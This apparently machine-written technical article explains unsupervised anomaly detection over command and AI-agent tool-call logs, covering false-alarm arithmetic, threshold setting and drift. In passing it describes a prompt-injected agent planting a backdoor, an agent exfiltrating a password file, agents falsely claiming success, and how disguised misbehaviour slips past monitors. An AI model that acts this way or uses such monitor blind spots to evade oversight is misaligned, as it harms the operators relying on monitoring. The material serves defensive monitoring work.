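# Unsupervised anomaly detection in command and tool-call logs when labels are scarce and normal behaviour changes

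## What the logs record and what a detector learns from them

Anomaly detection is the search for patterns in data that depart from expected behaviour. In computer security, it means searching activity logs for records that suggest an intruder, a dishonest user or, more recently, a misbehaving AI agent. An unsupervised detector does this without labelled examples of misbehaviour. It builds a description of usual behaviour from past records and flags new records that fit it poorly.

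Such detectors face two difficulties. Misbehaviour is rare, so there are few examples to test a detector against and most alerts are false. Normal behaviour also changes as people start new projects and programs are updated, so a description of it that fitted in March may fit poorly in June. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the whole field, already listed the shortage of labelled data and changes in normal behaviour among the main obstacles.

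### Three logs of one act

A log is a list of events in time order. A session is the events from one program run, login or agent task. For programs, the logged events are system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. For people, they are typed commands. For AI agents, which are language models that use outside functions to carry out tasks, they are tool calls, each with a name, arguments and a result. In the three invented sessions below, a file of customer records leaves the machine.

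| A program's system calls | A user's shell commands | An agent's tool calls, with results |
|---|---|---|
| `openat("customers.csv")` | `cd /srv/sales` | `search_files("customers")` → 1 match |
| `read(3)` | `gzip customers.csv` | `read_file("customers.csv")` → 4,112 rows |
| `connect("host-17")` | `scp customers.csv.gz host-17:` | `send_email(to="Ana", attach="customers.csv")` → sent |
| `write(4)` | `exit` | `write_note("Sent to Ana")` → saved |

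None of the three shows why, because the entries would be the same whether Ana is a colleague who needed the file by noon or somebody who is paying for stolen data.

Each log also has its own gaps. System-call logs record exactly what the operating system did, but not the request that started the program. Shell logs omit what the commands printed, and an account's owner and a thief with the password leave the same kind of record. Tool-call logs can hold more detail, since arguments and results are often in plain language, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for such records, makes capturing message content opt-in, so a log kept at the defaults may hold little beyond token counts and server addresses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, want operators to log far more,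 including the raw prompt, the origin of every retrieved document and the format of every tool result. Many agents get their tool results through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

Even a full tool-call log doesn't record what a tool does once it is called. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is asked to tidy up some code but reads a web page with hidden instructions and plants a backdoor instead. The tool-call log may show a successful "execute script", and the system-call log a shell process writing to a file. An agent doing its job could produce the same entries. The paper's program joins the two records by process ancestry, timing and matching arguments, and passes the result to a second language model. In one staged attack, an agent sent a password file to an outside server. The program condensed 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged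 the actions as inconsistent with the stated task. This single test doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but it does show that judging intent requires a record of both the task and the actions.

### From events to alerts

Most detectors turn records into alerts by the same process, which *LogGPT* (2023) divides into preprocessing, representation and detection. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) compared 96 variants of this process on each of seven collections of machine logs, using versions of the steps that are simple enough to follow by hand.

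Cleaning comes first. Their program puts every letter in lower case, turns every digit into 0 and shrinks runs of zeros to one, so that "Time 12:34:56" becomes "time 0:0:0" and two messages that differ only in the hour look alike. (A strange port number or a strange sum of money vanishes in the same way.)

The program then cuts each message into terms. A term can be a word, a run of three characters, or a code that a parser assigns to the whole message after separating the fixed wording from the parts that vary. System calls need little of this processing because an operating system has a fixed list of them. Chandola and colleagues counted 183 in one old version of SunOS. Tool calls are harder because, although the tool's name is a ready-made symbol, the arguments are often free text. Whoever builds the detector has to decide, for example, whether an email to Ana and an email to a stranger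 count as the same event. Finally, the program turns the terms into a vector, which in the simplest case lists how often each term occurs.

From past vectors the detector learns its baseline, the description of normal behaviour, and uses it to give each new event or session an anomaly score. The four detectors that Nyyssölä and colleagues compared do this in different ways:

- The out-of-vocabulary detector keeps the set of terms that occurred in training. The score is the number of terms in the new record that are missing from the set.
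- The rarity model gives a term that makes up a share *p* of the training data the value −log *p*, and takes a weighted average over the record. With natural logarithms, a term with a share of one in ten counts 2.3 and a term with a share of one in a thousand counts 6.9.
- K-means sorts the training vectors into clusters, and the score is the distance to the nearest cluster centre.
- Isolation forest cuts the data at random points along random features. A record that only a few cuts suffice to separate from the rest gets a high score.

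Other detectors learn the order of events. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) describes models that predict a hidden or future event from neighbouring events and classify a session as normal if the actual event is among the likely predictions.

All of these can be read as rough estimates of how probable a record would be if nothing were wrong. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) writes $p(x)$ for the density of normal behaviour at the record $x$, and gives as one possible score

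$$s(x) = -\log p(x).$$

The detector raises an alert when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to score records believed to be normal and pick the value that only a small share of the scores exceed, say one in a hundred. About one in a hundred new normal records will then raise an alert too, provided they resemble the old ones. Zahran, Rao and Teixeira (2021), in *Contextual Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Sequences*, set the threshold by simulation instead. They use the trained baseline to generate artificial sequences, which are normal by construction, and search for a threshold that flags no more than an acceptable number of them.

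Both methods control only false alarms. How much misbehaviour they miss depends on the scores of misbehaving sessions, which can't be identified without labels. Nyyssölä and colleagues set their threshold with a search procedure that tuned it against the labels for up to 20 rounds, and they stress that this would be impossible without labels.

An alert goes to a reviewer, which may be a person or a reviewing model. A reviewing model (called an "LLM judge" in many papers) is a language model that reads the session and judges whether the agent acted as it should. A session's label is a verdict, usually a person's, that the session was normal or misbehaving.

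### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a detector has scored 1,000 sessions, and that reviewers have since read every one of them and found misbehaviour in 20.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Normal | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of misbehaving sessions that the detector flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of normal sessions that it flagged, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that contain misbehaviour, 15 of 64, or 23%. The base rate is the share of all sessions that contain misbehaviour, which is 2% here. When the base rate falls, precision falls too, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.36 here.

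Recall, precision and the false positive rate all depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the scores rank the sessions. The 20 misbehaving sessions and 980 normal ones form 19,600 pairs of one misbehaving and one normal session. If the misbehaving session has the higher score in 17,640 of these pairs, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

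### Training with and without labels

In supervised training the data contain labelled examples of normal behaviour and of misbehaviour, and the detector learns to separate them. Training on normal data only requires somebody to vouch for the data, for instance by recording a system over a period when it ran properly. The least demanding course is to train on whatever the log holds, undetected misbehaviour included. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* describes such data as a mixture,

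$$P = (1-\eta)\,P^{+} + \eta\,P^{-},$$

where $P^{+}$ is the distribution of normal behaviour, $P^{-}$ that of anomalies, and $\eta$ the share of contamination.

The names for these settings are inconsistent. Chandola and colleagues call training on normal data only "semisupervised", and so does *LogGPT*. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* finds that usage confusing and treats the setting as in effect unsupervised, because people who train this way mostly assume their data is clean and seldom know it. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* also uses "unsupervised" for training on normal logs, and *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a study of radar data, uses the word for training on either clean or polluted data. A claim that an "unsupervised" detector did well therefore means little unless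 the reader knows what data it was trained on.

Anomalies in the training data matter because a detector trained on them has to treat rarity as the sign of bad behaviour. Nyyssölä and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.702 with the anomalies removed from the training data and 0.538 with them left in. Part of that gap is an artefact of the out-of-vocabulary detector, which cannot work once anomalous terms enter its vocabulary and then scores exactly 0.5. For the other three detectors, the published averages imply roughly 0.66 and 0.55. Anomalies are also common in some of the logs. In Spirit, a supercomputer log, two thirds of the lines are labelled anomalous, so a detector that looks for rare lines tends to do worse than guessing. In HDFS, the log of a distributed file system, about 3% of sequences are anomalous, and almost all the detectors did well even with those sequences left in.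 Misbehaviour by users and agents is presumably closer to the anomalies in HDFS, at least in how rare it is.

Even clean training data can be too sparse. *AnomalyGen* (2026) points out that sparse data leave the baseline incomplete, so valid behaviour that is missing from the training data looks anomalous.

### Kinds of anomaly and kinds of change

The simplest thing to look for is a single rare event that stands out from the rest, such as a call to `delete_database` by an agent that has only ever read files. Chandola and colleagues call this a point anomaly.

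A contextual anomaly is an event that is out of place in its sequence, though it may be common overall. Zahran and colleagues give the example of a listener who plays Metallica, Megadeth, Lady Gaga, Slayer and Submersed. Lady Gaga is the odd one out, but she is so popular overall that a simple model might instead flag Submersed, a much less popular metal band. To correct for this, they put other possible events in the same position, score each resulting sequence under the baseline, and divide each score by how common the inserted event is overall. They flag the original event if it ranks near the bottom.

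A collective anomaly is an unusual combination of steps that are each ordinary. The agent in the table of logs searched for a file, read it and sent an email. It may do each of these daily but never have done all three in a row with customer records. According to Chandola and colleagues, intrusions in system-call logs take this form, so methods that judge calls one at a time do not apply to them. A count of terms per session records which terms occur together but not their order.

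Normal behaviour can also move away from the baseline. Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data; a one-off outlier does not count, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. Drift is sudden when a company replaces its email tool overnight and every later agent session contains a new tool name. It is gradual when developers switch to a new editor one by one, so that old and new habits coexist while the new ones become more common. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes incremental drift, in which behaviour passes through intermediate stages with no clear boundary between old and new. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns after an absence, as when a company closes its accounts every December. The first instances of gradual drift are easy to mistake for random noise, as *Learning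 under Concept Drift* (2010) observes, and in a security log they are also easy to mistake for misbehaviour.

### Why labels are scarce, and what evidence remains

With enough labels, one could tune the threshold and tell a new habit from an attack, but incidents are few, and an organisation may know of only a handful in its own records. Review is also slow. At two minutes a session, a reviewer would need 33 hours to read the 1,000 sessions counted above and would find 20 examples of misbehaviour. The records are often private too, so outsiders cannot read and label them. An older version of the standard for agent records, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires any software that can capture prompts and completions to offer a way to turn the capture off, and lists data privacy as the first reason.

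Labels also become outdated. Chandola and colleagues note that new types of anomaly arise without labelled examples, and that malicious people adapt their actions to look normal. Investigating alerts produces some labels, but only for sessions that the detector flagged. The five sessions it missed in the example would stay unlabelled.

The shortage of labels hampers testing as much as training, since nobody can count the anomalies a detector missed without knowing where they are. Researchers can instead assume a recall and a false positive rate and calculate what follows, such as how precise alerts would be at a given base rate. The result holds for any detector with those rates, but the rates have to come from observation. In controlled experiments, researchers plant misbehaviour or collect known cases of it, so they can measure both rates directly. They also choose the kind and amount of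 misbehaviour in the data. Nyyssölä and colleagues built one of their data sets from 1,727 normal and 1,727 anomalous sequences, a base rate of one half, and precision on such data does not carry over to a log in which one session in ten thousand goes wrong.

A detector that monitors deployed agents faces the real base rate of misbehaviour and real changes in behaviour. Reviewers can measure precision from the alerts they read, but they mostly cannot measure recall, because misbehaviour that nobody noticed has no label.

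## Why rare misbehaviour produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector flags 90% of misbehaving sessions and only 1% of normal ones. If 20 out of 1,000,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, it flags 18 of those 20 and about 10,000 of the 999,980 normal sessions. Precision is 0.18%, so a reviewer has to open an average of about 560 alerts for each real one.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which here turns the probability of an alert given misbehaviour (recall) into the probability of misbehaviour given an alert (precision). With base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

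$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}, \qquad \text{or, as odds,} \qquad \frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{r}{f}.$$

In the second form, an alert multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by $r/f$, which is 90 here. This raises the odds from 1 to 49,999 before the alert to about 1 to 556 after it. For at least half the alerts to be real, the detector can flag at most 18 of the 999,980 normal sessions, a false positive rate of about 0.0018%. Better recall barely helps, because catching all 20 misbehaving sessions would raise precision only from 0.18% to 0.20%. Halving the false positive rate would almost double precision.

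### The base-rate fallacy

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they trust an alarm because the detector is accurate, without considering how rare the event it detects is. Axelsson applied this idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a small site with a few tens of workstations. Each day the site writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. That is 20 bad records in a million, the same base rate as above. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 normal events, two thirds of the alarms are real. If recall falls to 70% at the same false alarm rate, 58% are real. At one false alarm per 1,000 normal events, only about 2% are real,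 even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms rather than its ability to recognise intrusions.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but its inputs are assumptions. Axelsson called the probabilities subjective and wanted somebody to measure them. The claim that security staff stop responding when most alarms are false rested on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had tested it in intrusion detection. Axelsson also acknowledged that an intruder using a stolen identity may leave far more than ten records, which makes the intrusion easier to detect.

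The base-rate fallacy persists in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) found it in three of 30 papers from leading security conferences, and 77% of the authors who answered the accompanying survey agreed that it is common in the field.

Work on AI agents now reports precision at a stated base rate, but these base rates are high. *StepShield* (2026) tested a reviewing model with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate, and reports a precision of 60% at what it calls a realistic base rate of 8.1%. At a base rate of 20 in a million, the same model's precision would be 0.034%, or about one real alert in 2,900. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before an agent carries them out, assumes a base rate of 8%. It takes that figure from the share of user requests that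 are malicious, for lack of a closer proxy. Even at that rate, none of the models it tested reached both 70% precision and 75% recall. The base rate for a given deployment has to be found by observation.

### False alarms accumulate over a session

Many detectors score single events, and a session then raises an alert if any of its events does. If each normal event has probability $q$ of a false alarm and the events are independent, a normal session of $k$ events raises an alert with probability

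$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If a detector falsely flags 0.1% of normal events, and these errors are independent, a session of 500 normal events has a $1-0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 0.0018% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 28 million per event.

Events in one session are rarely independent, though. An agent that starts to use an unfamiliar tool may call it forty times, and every call looks odd for the same reason. Dependence doesn't change the average of 0.5 false alarms per session (500 × 0.001), but it can concentrate them in fewer sessions. If they come in bursts of ten, about 5% of normal sessions raise a false alarm, compared with 39% when events are independent. If all 500 events alarm together or not at all, the share is 0.1%. Dependence can also raise the share slightly, but never above 50%, which it reaches when no session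 has more than one false alarm.

Designers can avoid guessing at the dependence between steps by setting the threshold using whole sessions. *DreamGuard* (2026), a system that blocks risky agent actions, takes the highest score from each of a set of safe sessions and uses those maxima to set its threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does the same for scores that predict whether an agent will finish its task correctly. Since a session triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, the maxima reflect session length and any such dependence.

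A strict threshold also requires a lot of data. To keep the false alarm rate below $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, their method needs at least $\log\delta/\log(1-\alpha)$ sessions that someone has confirmed were successful. At 95% confidence, that is 299 sessions for a rate of 1% and about 166,000 for a rate of 0.0018%. With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

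### Setting a threshold without labels

The simplest rule is to review as many of the highest-scoring sessions as reviewers have time to read, such as the top 100 each day. This keeps the workload constant but does not guarantee that the alerts are accurate. If 20 sessions a day contain misbehaviour, precision cannot exceed 20%, and on a day without any, all 100 alerts are false.

Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, tested daily review budgets on the simulated logs of an organisation with 4,000 users. The detector scored each user's activity for each day (a user-day). The test period covered about 70 working days and contained 20 malicious user-days. With one of the models, analysts who read the 250 highest-scoring users each day would find 18 of the 20, but they would have to read about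 17,500 user-days to do so, a precision of about 0.1%. Tuor and colleagues accept this because they think a missed insider is far worse than a false alarm. They also assume that analysts recognise every real case they read, which is optimistic when about 999 in 1,000 of those user-days are innocent.

The quantile rule described earlier can still work with a little undetected misbehaviour in the past data when one past session in 1,000 exceeded the threshold, but not when only 0.0018% did. In a million past sessions, the 0.0018% threshold would be roughly the 18th highest score. If 20 of those sessions were bad and the detector ranked them near the top, the threshold would lie among their scores, and new misbehaviour of the same kind would often score below it.

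Conformal p-values turn the quantile rule into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set aside $n$ normal sessions that the detector did not train on, called the calibration set. For anomaly scores $s$, where high means odd, the p-value of a new session $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration sessions with a score of at least } s(x)}{n+1}.$$

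The detector raises an alert when $p(x) \le \alpha$. If the new session is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it ranks in the top fraction $\alpha$ and triggers an alert is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds even if the detector models behaviour poorly.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration sessions and the new normal session is the same whatever their order. This holds if the sessions are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but not if normal behaviour changed between them, for example between March and June.

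Even with exchangeability, a detector cannot raise any alert at the 0.0018% level with fewer than about 55,600 calibration sessions, because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ sessions is $1/(n+1)$. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an organisation has just one. Bates and colleagues show that with 1,600 calibration points and a target of 1%, the real false positive rate may well exceed 1.5%. Across calibration sets, the relative spread of the real rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. Reducing that spread to 10% at a target of 0.0018% would take over five million normal sessions.

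The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to control precision directly. It sorts the p-values of $m$ new sessions and flags the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alerts then stays below $q$, even though the p-values depend on one another through the shared calibration set. But if $q$ is one half and $m$ is a million, flagging 36 sessions, 18 of them falsely, requires p-values of at most 36 × 0.5 / 1,000,000, which is 0.0018% again. If the detector does not separate the sessions that sharply, the procedure flags few or none. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) also points out that the guarantee covers only the average, so the share of false alerts in a particular batch may be higher.

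### How little a sample reveals about recall

To estimate how many misbehaving sessions the detector misses, reviewers have to read sessions that it did not flag.

Suppose they read a random sample of $n$ unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong. If the true rate of misbehaviour among unflagged sessions were $p$, a clean sample would have probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the $p$ at which this falls to 5%, and because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3, the bound is about $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. (The minimum calibration size in *E-valuator* comes from the same equation, solved for $n$.)

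If reviewers read a sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that at most 1 unflagged session in 1,000 contains any. Reading the sample takes 100 hours at two minutes per session. The worked example has about 990,000 unflagged sessions, so the detector could still have missed up to 990 cases. It caught 18, so its recall could be as low as 1.8%, although the true figure is 90%, with two cases missed. To be 95% confident that the detector missed no more than two, reviewers would have to read about 625,000 unflagged sessions, or 63% of the total, and find no misbehaviour. This assumes that they recognise misbehaviour whenever they see it.

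### A high AUROC with useless precision

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to the alerts that reviewers will get. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write AUROC as one minus the average share of normal sessions that score higher than a misbehaving session, with the average taken over all misbehaving sessions.

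Two hypothetical detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can produce very different numbers of false alarms, because AUROC reflects only the mean share of normal sessions ranked above a misbehaving one. The first detector ranks 1% of the normal sessions above each of the 20 misbehaving ones. A reviewer working down the list reads about 10,000 normal sessions before reaching a misbehaving one, and precision never rises above 0.2%. The second detector ranks 19 of the 20 above every normal session, and ranks 20% of the normal sessions above the last one. The mean is still 1%, but the top 19 alerts are all real.

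Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, and Arp and colleagues recommend plotting precision against recall when misbehaviour is rare. McDermott and colleagues dispute that the area under that curve (AUPRC) is generally a better measure than AUROC for rare events. They show that AUPRC gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, and that whether this is desirable depends on how the detector is used, not on how rare misbehaviour is. If missed cases do the most harm, the errors that matter are misbehaving sessions with low scores, which AUPRC gives less weight. AUPRC can also favour improvements for whichever group of users has the higher base rate of misbehaviour.

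Only the top of the ranking matters for alert review, because nobody reads the rest. Arp and colleagues suggest computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a tolerable false positive rate. In the worked example, that rate would be a few thousandths of a percent, which is too small to measure with a test set of a few thousand normal sessions.

### Grouping, ranking and second checks

A security team doesn't have to read 10,000 alerts one by one. Software can group them, rank them or pass them to a cheaper reviewer first, and one can calculate how much each of these helps.

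Grouping alerts helps when many false alarms share a cause. If the 10,000 false alarms fall into groups of 50, and a reviewer can dismiss each group after reading one member, the reviewer has to read only 200 false alarms alongside the 18 real alerts, and precision rises to 8%. Reaching 50% would require an average group size of about 560. However, a real alert that looks like a common false alarm can be dismissed with its group.

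Ranking the alerts by score helps only if real alerts score higher than false ones. If scores above the threshold don't help separate the two, the top 100 of the 10,018 alerts contain 0.18 real ones on average. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) finds that the scores of real and false alarms from agent monitors overlap. It proposes a second model, trained on sessions the monitor confidently passed as safe, to find similar sessions among the alerts, but notes that the training sessions may not be representative of the false alarms.

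The second check is the strongest of these remedies. Suppose that a reviewing model reads every alert and people read only what it passes on, at two minutes a session:

| Second check | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Precision | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% | 334 |
| Keeps 90% of real and 1% of false alerts | 16 | 100 | 14% | 4 |
| Keeps 95.4% and 5.6%, the rates in *StepShield* | 17 | 560 | 3% | 19 |
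| Keeps 90% and 10% | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 34 |

In the second row, one person finds 16 of the 20 cases in half a working day. Precision is still far below 50%, but the problem is solved for practical purposes. The objection is therefore partly correct, because low precision in the first stage is tolerable if a later stage is accurate and takes little effort.

The false alarm rate in that row may be hard to achieve. *AgentForesight* (2026) trained a model to spot failing agent runs early. In its tests, false alarm rates on safe runs ranged from 2.37% for that model to over 97% for one of the small open models. A check that uses little compute need not be a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for agents that claim success on tasks they have failed, and found that simple word-frequency classifiers caught four to eight times as many cases as the best reviewing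 model for the same amount of human review. Those failures were common and the researchers had labels for them, so the result may not carry over to rare misbehaviour.

The table also applies error rates from ordinary sessions to sessions that the first detector has already flagged. A second model may well flag the same sessions, in which case the last row, or something worse, is the better guess. Their errors are more likely to be independent if the two checks use different evidence, for example if the first counts tool names and the second compares the actions with the task. Whatever evidence it uses, the second check can't recover sessions that the first detector missed, and it adds misses of its own. If each stage catches 90% of the misbehaving sessions it receives, the two together catch 81%.

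## Why gradual change and misbehaviour are hard to tell apart without labels

When an agent's sessions start to differ from the baseline, its operators can update the baseline or investigate the agent. Updating is right if normal behaviour has changed, but if the agent has started to misbehave, it trains the detector to treat misbehaviour as normal. Li, Malialis and colleagues (2024) note in *Unsupervised Incremental Learning with Dual Concept Drift Detection for Identifying Anomalous Sequences* that a leak in a water network can last for weeks, and that a monitor may mistake such a long anomaly for drift. They describe distinguishing the two as a key research challenge even when labels exist.

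### One change with two explanations

Suppose 1% of an agent's sessions send a file to an outside address in March, and 3% do in June. The company may have a new client who needs files, so more normal sessions send them. Or normal sessions may still send files at the March rate, while about 2% of all sessions are now thefts. If the thefts look like ordinary deliveries, both explanations fit the log equally well.

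In general, the sessions of period $t$ follow the same kind of mixture as contaminated training data, with the base rate $\pi_t$ as the share of misbehaviour:

$$P_t = (1-\pi_t)\,P_t^{+} + \pi_t\,P_t^{-}.$$

Unlabelled records reveal only $P_t$, and many combinations of the other three terms produce it. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives a formula for them. Leaving out the subscript $t$, one can take any share $d$ smaller than $\pi$ and write

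$$P = (1-\pi+d)\,Q^{+} + (\pi-d)\,P^{-}, \qquad Q^{+} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,P^{+} + d\,P^{-}}{1-\pi+d}.$$

This moves a share $d$ of all sessions from the misbehaving group to the normal one, and widens the definition of normal behaviour to include them. As $d$ approaches $\pi$, the share of misbehaving sessions approaches zero. Collecting more data cannot show which version is correct, because both describe the same distribution. Knowing the distribution of misbehaviour, $P^{-}$, exactly would not help either, because it is the same in both versions.

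Someone who knows $P^{-}$ can at least use the log to put an upper limit on the base rate. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives this limit as the smallest ratio, over all kinds of record, of the record's frequency in the log to its frequency among misbehaving sessions. If half of all thefts involve compressing the file first, and 0.1% of sessions compress a file, then at most 0.2% of sessions are thefts.

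The true base rate equals this limit if no part of normal behaviour, however small, has the same distribution as misbehaviour, an assumption called irreducibility. This is doubtful for file transfers, because honest colleagues compress and send files too. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, point out that irreducibility cannot in general be confirmed from unlabelled mixtures. They instead assume that two features of a record are independent of each other within each group, which can be checked on held-out data. Their method needs several logs that mix the same groups in different proportions, so it does not suit a March log and a June log if normal behaviour changed in between.

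### Changes that leave the log as it was

Some changes do not show in the records. Suppose an agent sends customer files to a contractor every week and continues after the contract ends in May. The June sessions look exactly like the April ones, even though the agent is now leaking the files.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes real drift, a change in what records mean ($p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is a record and $y$ its label), from virtual drift, a change in the records themselves ($p(x)$). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that a detector without labels can find real drift only if the records also change. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), unsupervised drift detectors rely on the two kinds of drift often happening together.

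It is easier to tell whether the records have changed at all. This amounts to testing whether a record's content is independent of its date, and *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a finance paper, cites a proof that some tests can detect any such dependence under broad conditions. But *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes label-free drift detectors as prone to false positives, because noise is hard to distinguish from a change in distribution. Tracking a model's average error is no substitute, since *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) finds that the link between a model's loss and real drift is vague and depends heavily on the model.

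### Assumptions that break the tie

Operators can choose between the two explanations of the extra file transfers if they know or assume something that is not in the log.

**Misbehaviour stays rare.** If at most 0.1% of sessions ever involve misbehaviour, thefts can account for at most about 0.1 percentage points of the 2-point change, and the rest must come from a change in normal behaviour. This assumption doesn't help to identify the cause of changes that affect fewer than one session in a thousand, which is the size of change that rare misbehaviour would produce. It also fails if a faulty version of an agent makes the same mistake in every session.

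Comparing users can help separate drift from misbehaviour, but not reliably. When a company replaces its email tool, everybody's records change, so a user whose records change alone deserves a closer look. But one person's records can also change for a good reason, such as a new job. And agents that run on the same language model may all start to misbehave together, which makes the change look harmless because it is shared.

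*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists ordinary reasons why a deployed system's behaviour may change, including new kinds of users, changes in the documents it retrieves and updates to the model. Operators know when a model was updated and can attribute a change on that day to the update, though misbehaviour may start on the same day or because of the update. They can rarely date a gradual change in what users ask for.

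A few labels can be enough to tell gradual change from misbehaviour when the two explanations predict very different numbers of thefts. If thefts caused the whole rise, about two thirds of the June sessions that sent a file outside are thefts. A reviewer could read five of these sessions at random in ten minutes, and would have only a 0.4% chance of finding all five innocent. If only one such session in 1,000 were a theft, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding one, by the rule of three. In either case, the reviewer may have to ask whoever requested the transfer whether it was legitimate.

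### How drift detectors work

A drift detector reduces each event, session or day to a number, such as the count of tool calls, and watches the sequence of numbers for a change. Xie writes the time of the alarm as

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\ldots,Z_t) > b\},$$

which is the first time that a statistic $W_t$, computed from the numbers $Z_1$ to $Z_t$, exceeds a threshold $b$. Detectors differ mainly in the choice of $W_t$.

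CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable on their own. Let $x_t$ be the difference between today's count and the expected count. The detector starts with $g_0 = 0$ and computes

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

It raises an alarm when $g_t > h$, then resets to zero. The allowance $k$ is the daily deviation it tolerates. Suppose the expected count is 100 calls a day, with $k = 5$ and $h = 30$, and an agent makes 112, 103, 115, 109, 114 and 110 calls over six days. The sum $g_t$ is then 7, 5, 15, 19, 28 and 33, so the alarm comes on the sixth day, although no day was more than 15 calls above expectation. This version detects only increases, so detecting decreases requires a second sum with the signs reversed.

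The Page–Hinkley test replaces the expected count with the average of all the data so far. If $x_t$ is now the count itself and $\bar{x}_t$ the average up to day $t$, the test computes

$$U_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - \bar{x}_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $U_T$ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than $h$. Subtracting the lowest value has the same effect as resetting CUSUM at zero. The moving average makes a difference, though, because it gradually takes in the change that the test is looking for. Suppose that an agent makes 100 calls a day for 100 days and 110 a day from then on. With $k = 5$ and $h = 30$, the alarm comes on the seventh day after the change. If $h$ were 200, it would never come. The average would rise until the daily excess over it fell below 5, and the accumulated sum would peak at about 190 after another 100 days and then decline.

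ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It repeatedly splits the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$ values, $n$ in total, and compares their averages. If for some split

$$|\bar{x}_0 - \bar{x}_1| > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{n_0}+\tfrac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\tfrac{4n}{\delta}},$$

it concludes that the average has changed and drops the older part. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray by chance, and $\delta$ bounds the probability of a false cut at each step. (Gama and colleagues define the harmonic mean in their version of the formula with an extra factor of 2, which makes the threshold smaller by a factor of √2.) The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, without anybody having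 to choose its length.

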